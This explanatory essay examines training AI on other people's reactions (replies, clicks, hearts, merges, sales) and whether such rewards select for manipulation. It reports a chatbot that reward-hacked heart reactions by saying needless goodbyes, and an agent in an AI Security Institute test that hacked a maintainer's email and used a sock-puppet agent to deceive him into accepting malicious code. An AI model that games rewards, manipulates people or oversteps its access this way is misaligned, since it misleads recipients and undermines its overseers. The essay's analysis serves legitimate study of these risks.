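# Training AI on outcomes that depend on other people's reactions

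## What it means to reward an AI for how other people react

Developers can train an AI system on how other people respond to its actions. For example, a software company might set up an agent (an AI model that can act through tools, here an email account) to interest strangers in the company's product. Whenever a stranger replies, the training program gives that email a point, without anyone having to check whether the email is true. After many rounds, the agent writes more of the kind of email that gets replies.

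The count is crude. Nylas, which sells email software to developers, publishes sample code for calculating an outreach agent's reply rate. The code counts a conversation as answered if the newest message received is later than the newest message sent, so "Let's talk on Tuesday" and "take me off your list" both count. Nylas advises developers to feed the rate back into the agent's prompt or its decision to send. This is a looser form of feedback than training because the model itself does not change, but it still relies on the reply rate.

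### How the training works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model produces an attempt, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the notation of *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), slightly simplified, a model π receives a prompt x and produces a response y, and training raises the expected reward

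$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}[R(x,y)],$$

which is the average score over all the responses the model might give, weighted by how likely it is to give them. For the outreach agent, x is what the company knows about the recipient, y is the email, and R is 1 for a reply and 0 for silence.

One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same prompt. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses GRPO for negotiation. Suppose a model drafts eight emails to one stranger, and two of them would get a reply. If a reply earns a reward of 1 and no reply earns 0, the average is 0.25, so the two successful drafts score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. The update then shifts the model toward the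 two successful drafts, regardless of why they would have gotten replies.

A stranger can receive only one first email, so a developer who needs eight comparable reactions has to find a stand-in for the stranger. Some use a simulated audience, in which other language models play the customers or jurors. Others use a reward model, which learns from past reactions to predict new ones. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta used a reward model to train a model that writes advertisements. The reward model learned to predict which of two ads would draw more clicks. It was right about 57% of the time on pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Training could reliably raise the predicted score, but after a certain number of steps the text started to become irrelevant or repetitive.

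The reply count is an outcome reward because the training program computes it from what happened after the email went out. If a supervisor instead scored each draft on its merits, ignoring the replies, that would be process-based supervision. Many outcome rewards don't depend on anyone's reaction. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned from mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. The reply count is a reaction reward, which is an outcome reward that depends on how people respond.

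If the reply count is also the only thing the training optimises, with no penalty for how the agent got the reply, the company is doing outcome-only training. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, write out a reward of this type for a model that plays a prosecutor before a simulated juror:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

Here μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of conviction, μ₃ is that probability after three rounds of argument, and r_f is a score for correct formatting. The formula has no term for whether the prosecutor's claims appear in the evidence.

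### Four kinds of reaction

Recipients' replies are easy to collect and usually arrive within days, but they don't show the recipient's mood or whether the exchange did the recipient any good. *Trained Miniatures* (2025) lists the reply rate for sales emails next to the unsubscribe rate, and an agent rewarded only for replies isn't penalized when people unsubscribe. Learning from successful requests can also mislead an agent, because a request may have succeeded due to facts about the sender's life that don't apply to anyone else. *Building AI Agents to Improve Job Referral Requests to Strangers* (2026) describes agents that rewrite a job-seeker's request, guided by examples with a high predicted chance of success. The designers had to guard against polished but irrelevant examples, such as ones that mention children and a laid-off husband when the job-seeker is a single man in his twenties.

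An approval comes from someone with the authority to give it, such as a funder who accepts a grant application or a maintainer who merges a code change (accepts it into a software project). Grant decisions can take months, but maintainers sometimes merge code within minutes. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of AI agents' changes meant to improve software's performance and 65% of humans'. The median wait for merged changes was 2.65 hours for humans and 0.03 hours for agents, which is under two minutes and leaves little time to measure whether the change made the software faster.

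A merge may often involve no third party. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that when the operator running the agent can also merge its changes, as with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the agent's fixes do about as well as a maintainer's own work. In five projects with many changes from both agents and humans, 41% of the agents' changes were merged, compared with 80% of the humans'. Nearly all the agent changes came from Devin. Part of the gap arose because other people approved the agents' changes less often, and the rest because humans merged their own work without approval. Differences in who can merge may explain much of the spread in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), where projects merged 81.6% of bug fixes from Codex but only 42.4% from GitHub Copilot and 42.9% from Devin. A developer who rewards merges is therefore partly rewarding the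 operator's own decision to merge. A merge also doesn't show whether the change will cause trouble a year later, no matter who approved it.

A conversion is the step a seller wants the customer to take, usually a purchase or a sign-up. It is a stronger signal than a reply because the customer has to commit to something, but it is slow and rare. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks sales leads for human specialists but does not write the messages. The system allows 30 days for a lead to convert and updates monthly, and only about 1.5% of its 16.5 million deployment samples were positive. At that rate, eight attempts would include no conversions nearly nine times in ten. GRPO learns nothing when all eight scores are equal, which is one reason a developer might reward replies instead.

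Conversion rates also don't measure how the seller made the sale. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports a randomised trial of his own company's sales agent on 100 live websites with 14.8 million visitors. The agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, but that figure doesn't show whether customers found the right product or gave in to pressure. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) scores a sales agent's compliance with regulations separately from its conversion rate, which seems wise, because a sale that breaks the rules still counts as a conversion.

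In a negotiation, the other side reacts turn by turn, and the reward comes at the end as a price or a share of the gains. The seller agent in *Learning to Sell* (2026) was rewarded for extracting surplus while keeping to its constraints. Over the first 20 training steps it closed fewer deals because it began rejecting low opening offers. The deal rate recovered as it learned to make better counter-offers. A competent human seller also rejects low offers and counters them. But a reward based on the seller's surplus doesn't measure what the buyer got from the deal or whether the buyer would come back.

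### The stranger is not the customer

In the email case, the software company is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The sales employee who gives the agent instructions is its user. The recipient is a third party, whom the agent affects but does not serve. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. They count Anthropic, the businesses that deploy the model and its users as principals. They want the model to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests.

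The roles can overlap. A shopper who chats with a sales agent on a website is a user in Anthropic's sense, but a reward based on revenue serves the shop. With respect to that reward, the shopper is in roughly the same position as the email's recipient.

AI systems are already trained on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that, without constraints, RLHF probably gives a system an incentive to win the raters' approval by any means, such as sounding authoritative when it is wrong.

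When the ratings come from the AI's own users, though, the raters chose the AI and want it to work for them. If they notice that it has misled them, they can lower their rating or leave. The recipient of a sales email didn't choose the AI and may want the opposite of what the principal wants, as when they negotiate a price and every dollar one side gains comes from the other. The recipient also usually has no way to contact whoever trains the agent. A complaint goes to the sender and is counted as a reply under the Nylas measure.

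### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence on belief or behaviour and treats manipulation as a harmful part of it. It is less confusing to use the word only for what the study calls rational persuasion, which is influence through facts and reasons that the other person can weigh and reject. An email that accurately states what the product does and costs is persuasion in this narrower sense. An email from a security firm that opens with a harrowing, true account of a burglary is a borderline case. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) discusses a similar example, graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may add no information but are not obviously manipulative.

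Manipulation influences people by misleading them, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness, whereas persuasion gives them good reasons. A fake deadline in the email would be manipulation. Framing is harder to classify. Patients seem more willing to choose an operation when they are told it has a 90% survival rate than when they are told it has a 10% fatality rate, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating them. The outreach agent faces the same choice when it can write either "nine in ten customers renew" or "one in ten leaves".

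Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs, and even true statements can deceive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. An equivalent in the email would be "two of your competitors signed up this spring", which is true but omits that both have since cancelled.

Many definitions also require the deceiver to know that the belief is false, which is awkward to apply to a language model. Wei and colleagues therefore separate deception, where the model makes a claim it recognises as unsupported, from hallucination, where it fails to recognise this. "Fabrication" means a factual claim with no support in the information the AI was given, and it covers both cases, which leave the recipient believing the same falsehood.

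A popular alternative defines manipulation by its secrecy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting their vulnerabilities. But much manipulation is open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of a father who tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. She knows what he is doing. Hidden influence can also be innocent, as when a patient doesn't notice what a nurse is doing during an operation. Carroll and colleagues still think manipulation probably has to be covert, because they class open influence without the target's assent as coercion. But the father doesn't seem to coerce his daughter, since he takes away none of her options.

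People who accept the definition still have to say what must be hidden. The recipient of the email may not know that an AI wrote it, that training selected its wording to get replies, or which phrase led them to reply. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any one answer fits every context. Asking recipients is unreliable because the question itself may prompt them to say yes, and the designers may not understand the system's tactics either.

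Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to get round this in *CogManip* by having an AI judge score 15 manipulation strategies from both the model's messages and its private reasoning. In their tests, a language model played the user, and its resistance tended to be much weaker when the tested model was more manipulative (a correlation of about −0.89). In a study of 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so counting manipulative emails is evidently not enough to measure their effect on people.

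### Where the two sides part

Supporters of reaction rewards hold that a model can learn more about what works from real outcomes than from a rater's opinion. This was Meta's reason for replacing a single annotator's preferences, which might be unrepresentative, with click-through rates. Critics hold that such rewards select for manipulation, because they do not distinguish between honest and misleading tactics that raise the score.

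The disagreement is largely about facts, such as what models actually learn under these rewards and whether real audiences fall for the tactics that work on simulated ones. The period over which the reward is measured also matters. If misled customers unsubscribe, return the goods or warn their friends, a long enough period might lead the reward to punish manipulation that a reply count would encourage. If it does not, the question is whether supervising the agent's conduct, or adding penalties to the outcome reward, would remove the problem without requiring more than developers are willing to give up.

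## The case for learning from real outcomes

The software company in the email example wants customers, and it cares what a supervisor thinks of an email only because the supervisor may know what attracts them. The supervisor's rating is a forecast, whereas a sale is the result the company wants and a reply is at least a step towards one. If supervisors forecast badly, a model that learns from their ratings will learn their mistakes. If they forecast well, the model may become about as good as they are, but it gets no extra reward when an email works better than they expected.

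### Silver and Sutton's argument

Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, make this argument about AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates what a model did before anyone has seen the consequences. In one of their examples, an expert who only reads a cake recipe may mark down a strange combination of ingredients that tastes wonderful, and the model will then stop suggesting it. If people bake the cake and report how it tasted, the model can learn something the expert didn't know.

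Silver and Sutton call a reward "grounded" when it measures the effects of an action. Their possible examples include exam results and energy consumption, but also profit, sales and likes, so their proposal includes rewards that depend on other people's reactions.

Advocates of learning from real outcomes find their best evidence in games and mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Imitating people would probably not have been enough in either case.

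A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so AlphaProof could raise its score only by proving statements. A sales email can make a sale even if it is misleading. Removing the supervisor lets the model discover good emails that the supervisor would have undervalued, but it also lets through misleading ones that the supervisor would have rejected.

Silver and Sutton know that a badly chosen reward can do damage, and their answer is to keep adjusting it. A user might ask an assistant to "improve my fitness". A neural network would turn that goal into a reward by combining signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and the system would use those reports to change how it combines the signals. In symbols, the plan is roughly

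$$\max_{\phi}\; U(\pi_\phi), \qquad \text{where } \pi_\phi \text{ maximises } \mathbb{E}[R_\phi].$$

Here R is the reward built from measured signals, φ is the set of weights used to combine them, π is the agent trained on that reward, and U is the user's satisfaction with the agent. If an agent were maximising paperclips, signs of human concern would change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this with the way people revise the goals they set for one another when someone games them. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

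This answer works better for a fitness assistant than for an outreach agent. The fitness assistant gets feedback from the person whose fitness is at stake, but the outreach agent gets it from a sales employee. If the employee is happy with the number of replies, U is high and nothing prompts a correction, even if the emails misled many recipients. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could notice people's distress and change its behaviour, which might cover recipients, but the mechanism they describe relies on the user's feedback. A reply to their paper, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that learning from experience will produce superhuman capabilities but "strenuously" rejects the plan for steering those capabilities.

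### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta has tried a limited version of the idea on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes AdLlama, Meta's model for rewriting advertisements. An advertiser types in some text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five to run.

The reward model came from a practice that predates the tool. Advertisers were already testing several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same image, title and target audience. If one version drew more clicks per view, the text was the likely reason. Meta collected about 7 million such pairs, using only English texts with at least 2,000 views each. It then trained the reward model to give each text a score r, so that the probability of one text beating another was

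$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores one point higher has a 73% chance. Meta also tried directly predicting each ad's click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click), but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

AdLlama then learned to write text that maximises

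$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y),$$

where x is the advertiser's original and y is the rewrite. KL measures how far the model has drifted from the version that training began with, and the last term discourages long ads, which the model otherwise tended to write. The constants β and α set the strength of the two penalties. Staying close to the starting model may discourage some wild claims, but there is no penalty for a false one.

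For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had learned to imitate a curated set of ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Given the standard error, the true gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also seemed to like its suggestions, since they created 18.5% more variations than the other group while making about the same number of ads.

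That is a useful gain from a reward model that was only a little better than guessing, but it gives Silver and Sutton only limited support. The comparison model had learned by imitation, and no group of advertisers received a model trained on human ratings, so the test can't show that training on clicks works better than training on ratings. AdLlama also learned from a fixed record of ads that people had written, so it couldn't try new kinds of ads on the public and learn from the response. Silver and Sutton expect the largest gains from that kind of learning.

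Meta tracked clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, none of which shows whether the ads were accurate. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran, so they could reject false claims about their products, though an advertiser who profits from an exaggeration has less reason to reject it.

### What sales staff miss

Two studies of sales staff give some support to the claim that people are poor judges of what will work. However, both concern whom to call and when to hang up, and no one in either study was asked to predict which message would succeed.

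The first is *SalesLoop*, the system that ranks leads for a car manufacturer's sales specialists. Its reward for a lead is

$$R = y \cdot \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)} \cdot \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{30}\right),$$

where y is 1 if the lead converts within 30 days and 0 otherwise, k is the position at which the system ranked the lead, and τ is the number of days the conversion took. A lead that the system ranked first and that converted on day 15 earns 0.5. The same conversion from a lead in 1,000th place earns about 0.05, because the system nearly overlooked it.

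In a 160-day trial with 280 specialists in two Chinese provinces, half worked from rankings that the system updated each month and half from rankings by a frozen copy of the starting model. The updated rankings produced 4.7% more conversions in one province (2,142 against 2,046, p = 0.047) and 8.7% more in the other (2,653 against 2,441, p = 0.002). In the first province, the updated system was behind for roughly the first 70 days, so a shorter trial might have led to the opposite conclusion.

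The comparison with human judgement comes from before the monthly updates began. The starting model, which had learned from past conversions, picked out leads that specialists had not marked as promising. Within two weeks, 4.66% of these leads converted, compared with 2.05% of the leads the specialists had marked. Some of that gap could reflect extra effort on the leads the system recommended, since conversion depends on the follow-up as well as the lead.

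Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, studied 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications firm tried to get its mobile customers to switch electricity provider. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale, and failed calls took up 82% of the time. The researchers wanted a model that could monitor a call and signal when the salesperson should give up.

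The researchers counted each sale as 1 and subtracted about 0.017 for each minute on the phone, which is the number of sales a minute would bring in on other calls. For each recorded call, they calculated when quitting would have given the best total. The best choice was to quit at the first opportunity if the call failed and to stay on the line if it succeeded. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to make the same decisions from the transcript so far. The model learned by imitating decisions worked out in hindsight, not by reinforcement learning, but those decisions were still based on the outcomes of the calls rather than a manager's opinion. A reinforcement-learning method that they tried for comparison did much worse, with an expected gain in sales of 4% at best.

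In a test on 2,438 unseen calls, the model could recommend ending a call after 60 or 90 seconds. Following its advice would have cut call time by 36% and lost 4 of 132 sales. If salespeople spent the saved hours on new calls with the usual success rate, sales would rise by 33%. A more aggressive version, which could also recommend ending a call after 30 seconds, would have cut call time by 54% and lost 22 of the 132 sales, but raised expected sales by 37% once new calls were included. These are calculations from recordings, and nobody has yet shown that staff who follow the advice sell more. On a different campaign six months later, the expected gain from the aggressive version fell to 16%.

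The salespeople's own decisions about when to hang up were crude. The best predictor of whether they would hang up was the phrase "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), but customers said it in the first minute of only 7.4% of failed calls. The model detected subtler signs, such as a customer still asking who was calling. A separate GPT-4.1 model rated the calls after one minute, and the 60% it rated most likely to fail all failed. Salespeople had spent an average of 2.3 minutes on each of those. Their decisions may have suffered more from divided attention than from poor judgement, because they were also trying to hold a conversation.

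The model's learned behavior here looks benign, and even helpful to customers who wanted to get off the phone, largely because the model could only wait or quit. A model that could speak could also earn the same reward by pressuring people into contracts. *SalesLoop* never writes to customers either, though a ranking system could in principle learn to find the customers who give in most easily.

### Chatbots trained for hearts

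In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. They argue against using expert raters because these raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities.

Users leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so the team again needed a reward model. They trained it to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, using a million examples in which the share with hearts was raised to 10%. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. AdLlama's reward model did much worse on individual pairs, but those are harder to predict than an average over thousands of replies.

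As well as real outcomes, the chatbot learned from a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3), both based on expert judgements. The team compared three versions in live tests with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
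| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, and the most heavily trained version sometimes did so repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

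Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. They report no visible hacking in the milder version, but its rate of goodbyes had nearly tripled. They also say the 28% gain maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with their own helpfulness scores. Their remedy was to put less weight on hearts.

Needless goodbyes are easy to spot and fairly harmless. More seriously, the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so training the chatbot to earn hearts did little to reward accuracy. These problems arose even though the people reacting were the chatbot's own users, who can at least stop using it.

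### Do honest messages win?

Supporters can reply that clicks and hearts are measured too early, and that honest messages usually do better once repeat purchases and word of mouth are counted.

Suppose an honest email wins 5 customers out of 100 recipients and a misleading one wins 8. Each purchase is $100. The honest email's customers each come back twice, while the others never return. The misleading email brings in more from first purchases, $800 to $500, but the honest one brings in more overall, $1,500 to $800. If only half the honest email's customers came back, and only once, its total would be $750, less than the misleading email's $800. So the claim depends on how much repeat business there is, whether customers find out that the email misled them, and whether the reward is still being measured when they react. The claim is close to its weakest when the recipient is a stranger who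 gets one email and knows none of the other recipients.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the claim. It reports seven randomised experiments at a large cross-border online retailer, each adding generative AI to a different part of the business. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with an automatic message that no help was available, but made no detectable difference compared with human agents. AI that interpreted search queries raised sales by 2.9%, and AI-written product descriptions by 2.1%. The effects of AI-written push notifications (+1.6%) and Google ad titles (−4.5%) on sales were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

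The researchers worried that AI might be selling more by misleading people, so they tracked returns for a year after purchase. Returns did not rise in any of the four experiments with return data. They fell by 3.9% for the product descriptions and by 11.4% for the push notifications, and customer ratings did not get worse. If the AI had been persuading customers to buy things they didn't want, at least some of them would probably have returned the goods. The product descriptions also helped most where there had previously been little or no text, which suggests that customers were learning something useful.

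This is good evidence that AI can raise sales without causing widespread regret. It is much weaker evidence that honest messages work better than misleading ones, because the experiments compared AI with the retailer's earlier practices, not honest text with misleading text. Fang and colleagues could not read the chatbot's conversations or separate the effect of information from that of persuasion. They had no data on repeat purchases or trust, and they note that customers may keep a disappointing product if returning it is too much trouble. Inexperienced customers responded most, perhaps because they needed the information or because they were easier to persuade.

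Fang and colleagues also don't describe training any of these systems on sales, so their results can't show what a model would learn if sales were its reward. In their advertising experiment, the AI rewrote the title of a pair of sunglasses and dropped the words "New Arrival". The researchers suspect that the ads drew less attention because they lost such popular phrases. A model trained on clicks would probably learn to put the phrase back, whether or not the sunglasses were new.

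The other deployments assumed a link between early reactions and lasting value, or did not address it. Meta's advertising team used clicks as a stand-in for purchases because purchases were too rare. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who left them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, but they did not show that training for more hearts made anyone stay. *SalesLoop* stops counting after 30 days and leaves customers' long-term value to future work. Manzoor and colleagues counted a sale as soon as the customer confirmed the contract, even if the customer regretted the switch a month later. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive honest or misleading messages and follow them for months, as some long-run marketing experiments have done with other sales tactics.

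## The case that reaction rewards select for manipulation

Critics of reaction rewards argue that a developer who rewards replies to emails will get more of whatever brings replies, and that this will sometimes include manipulation. They can argue this while accepting that honest emails often work. The amount of manipulation depends on how often the model misleads people before training, how many extra replies it gains by doing so, and how strongly training reinforces emails that get replies.

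### What trial and error can find

In his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano explains the worry with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of how he behaves and search it for something that will win his vote. It is harder to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Nobody can check a week later whether he got the answer right, so whoever helps him has to understand why their advice would be good for him.

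Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, gives several similar pairs of goals, such as reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime. The measurable goal is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies.

In the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo objected that a system with a detailed understanding of the world doesn't need trial and error. Developers could teach it to reason well on tasks with quick feedback, and it might then pursue subtler goals on tasks with slow feedback, much as people learn sophisticated ideas from instructions. Christiano answered that the developers are the ones using trial and error, because they don't understand what the system is doing and so choose it by its results. An agent might know exactly which recipients would regret buying the product, but a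 developer who keeps whichever version gets the most replies isn't selecting for agents that avoid contacting those people. Christiano thought it unclear whether models would generalise from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones.

The 2019 essay relied more on reasoning than on evidence. Christiano made much the same complaint when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, saying that training gives AI an incentive to score well, which is not the same as helping people. But there was now an example, which Field (2026) describes in *'Sock puppets'*. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent also hacked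 the maintainer's email.

The agent tried to get a third party's approval by deception. However, there is no indication in the account that it learned to do this from training on approvals. The case is better evidence that models can manipulate people than that reaction rewards make them do it.

In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. The argument about replies to sales emails doesn't depend on that forecast. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects fixing flawed rewards and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. Carl Shulman, commenting on *What failure looks like*, expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to reverse much of the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. If they had already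 lost the power to do so, Shulman thought they would go on to lose nearly all control.

### From 1% to 60%

Selection could work as follows. Suppose the outreach agent's honest emails get replies 5% of the time and its misleading ones 6%. Before training, 1% of its drafts are misleading. A reply earns 1 point, so the expected reward is 0.05 for an honest draft and 0.06 for a misleading one.

As in AdLlama's training, β is the price of drifting from the starting model. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and drift, then

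$$\text{new share} \;\propto\; \text{old share} \times e^{\,\text{reward}/\beta}.$$

The formula follows from a simple condition. At the best trade-off, moving a little more probability from honest drafts to misleading ones must gain nothing. The move gains 0.01 in reward. It costs β multiplied by the change so far in the log of the odds (the ratio of misleading to honest drafts). Setting the two equal gives

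$$\frac{\text{misleading}_{\text{new}}}{\text{honest}_{\text{new}}} = \frac{\text{misleading}_{\text{old}}}{\text{honest}_{\text{old}}} \times e^{\,0.01/\beta}.$$

The odds start at 1 to 99. A lower β makes drifting cheaper, so the same one-point gap moves the model further.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Misleading share | Overall reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 5.03% |
| 0.005 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 5.07% |
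| 0.002 | 148 | 60% | 5.60% |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 6.00% |

The effect of β depends on its size relative to the gap in reward between the two kinds of email, because multiplying the reward and β by 100 would give the same result. The model barely changes when β equals the gap, but most of its emails are misleading when β is a fifth of the gap. The company would then see its reply rate rise from 5.01% to 5.60% and would probably be pleased.

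The effects of gentle training can also accumulate. Suppose the company trains at β = 0.01 once a month, each time starting from the previous month's model and penalising drift only from that model. Each round multiplies the odds by 2.7, so after five months the misleading share is again 60%.

The calculation assumes that the training can detect the gap, which takes a lot of email. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs roughly

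$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.055 \times 0.945}{0.01^2} \approx 8{,}300$$

emails of each kind, where p is the average reply rate and Δ is the gap. A company that sends 200 emails a week would need more than a year and a half. One that sends 100,000 a day would need about four hours. With only 500 emails of each kind, the honest version would do at least as well about a quarter of the time by chance.

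If the company sends whatever its model writes without running a test, only 1% of the emails are misleading, and it needs about 450,000 emails to have the same chance of detecting the gap. Training adjusts the model even when the difference isn't statistically significant, but with few replies, noise will mostly hide a one-point difference. Large deployers will therefore tend to be the first to learn that misleading emails work. A small company could still get a model that has learned this if the model was trained on replies to many companies' emails.

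So far the reward has ignored what happens when people find out. Suppose that a misleading email leads to a recorded complaint with probability q and that each complaint costs c points. The email's expected reward is then 0.06 − qc, and its advantage vanishes when

$$q \times c = 0.01.$$

If one in thirty of the people who reply later complains, q is 0.002, so the penalty for a complaint has to equal the reward for five replies to cancel the misleading email's advantage. If it equals the reward for ten, the honest email is one point ahead. Training at β = 0.002, which previously raised the misleading share to 60%, would then cut it to less than 0.01%, because selection favours whichever email the reward favours. But the Nylas measure counts a complaint as a reply, which makes the penalty, c, negative.

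### Persuading a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that discounting what a salesperson says isn't enough to protect recipients, even if they reason perfectly and the salesperson never lies.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no further evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor orders an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts only the guilty 30%.

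The prosecutor can do better by ordering a less informative investigation. It always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it reports "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. Out of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" report. The judge knows these probabilities and works out that a "guilty" report means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent.

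The investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. Following the report also gives 70 right verdicts, because the judge convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones.

A software company could do much the same. Suppose its product suits 30 of every 100 companies, and recipients reply if they think there is at least a 50% chance it suits them. The software company offers a free assessment that recommends the product to all 30 of those companies and to 30 of the other 70. It gets 60 replies, while a perfectly accurate assessment would get 30. If recipients know how the assessment works, they aren't deceived, and it is doubtful that this counts as manipulation. But the reward has doubled, and recipients make no better decisions than if they had ignored the email.

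Real recipients are worse off than the judge. They usually don't know how the company designed the assessment, so they may take a recommendation to mean much more than a 50% chance. Kamenica and Gentzkow also require the prosecutor to report the full result, whatever it is. The outreach agent has no such duty, and neither did the simulated prosecutor that Wei and colleagues trained. An agent that can withhold bad results may do even better with trusting recipients, though a perfectly rational recipient would treat its silence as bad news.

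The prosecutor needs to know the judge's starting beliefs to design the investigation. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The guilt rate could then be anywhere from 20%, if each convicted defendant had an even chance of being guilty, to nearly 70%, if every convicted defendant was certainly guilty and the acquittals were close calls. An agent that knows only its reply rate similarly knows little about what recipients believe. But it can learn which emails work by sending thousands of them, even if it never learns why they work.

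In Kamenica and Gentzkow's mathematics, some rewards also favor honest messages. The prosecutor gains because a conviction, like a reply, is all or nothing: a judge who is 50% sure convicts just as a judge who is 100% sure does. Suppose instead that the reward is the size of an order, which grows with the square of the customer's confidence. A fully accurate assessment would earn an average of 0.30 (30% of customers at full confidence). The misleadingly generous one would earn 0.15 (60% of customers at half confidence, which counts for a quarter), and no assessment would earn 0.09. In general, full disclosure is the best policy when the sender's payoff curves upward like this.

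### Changing the audience

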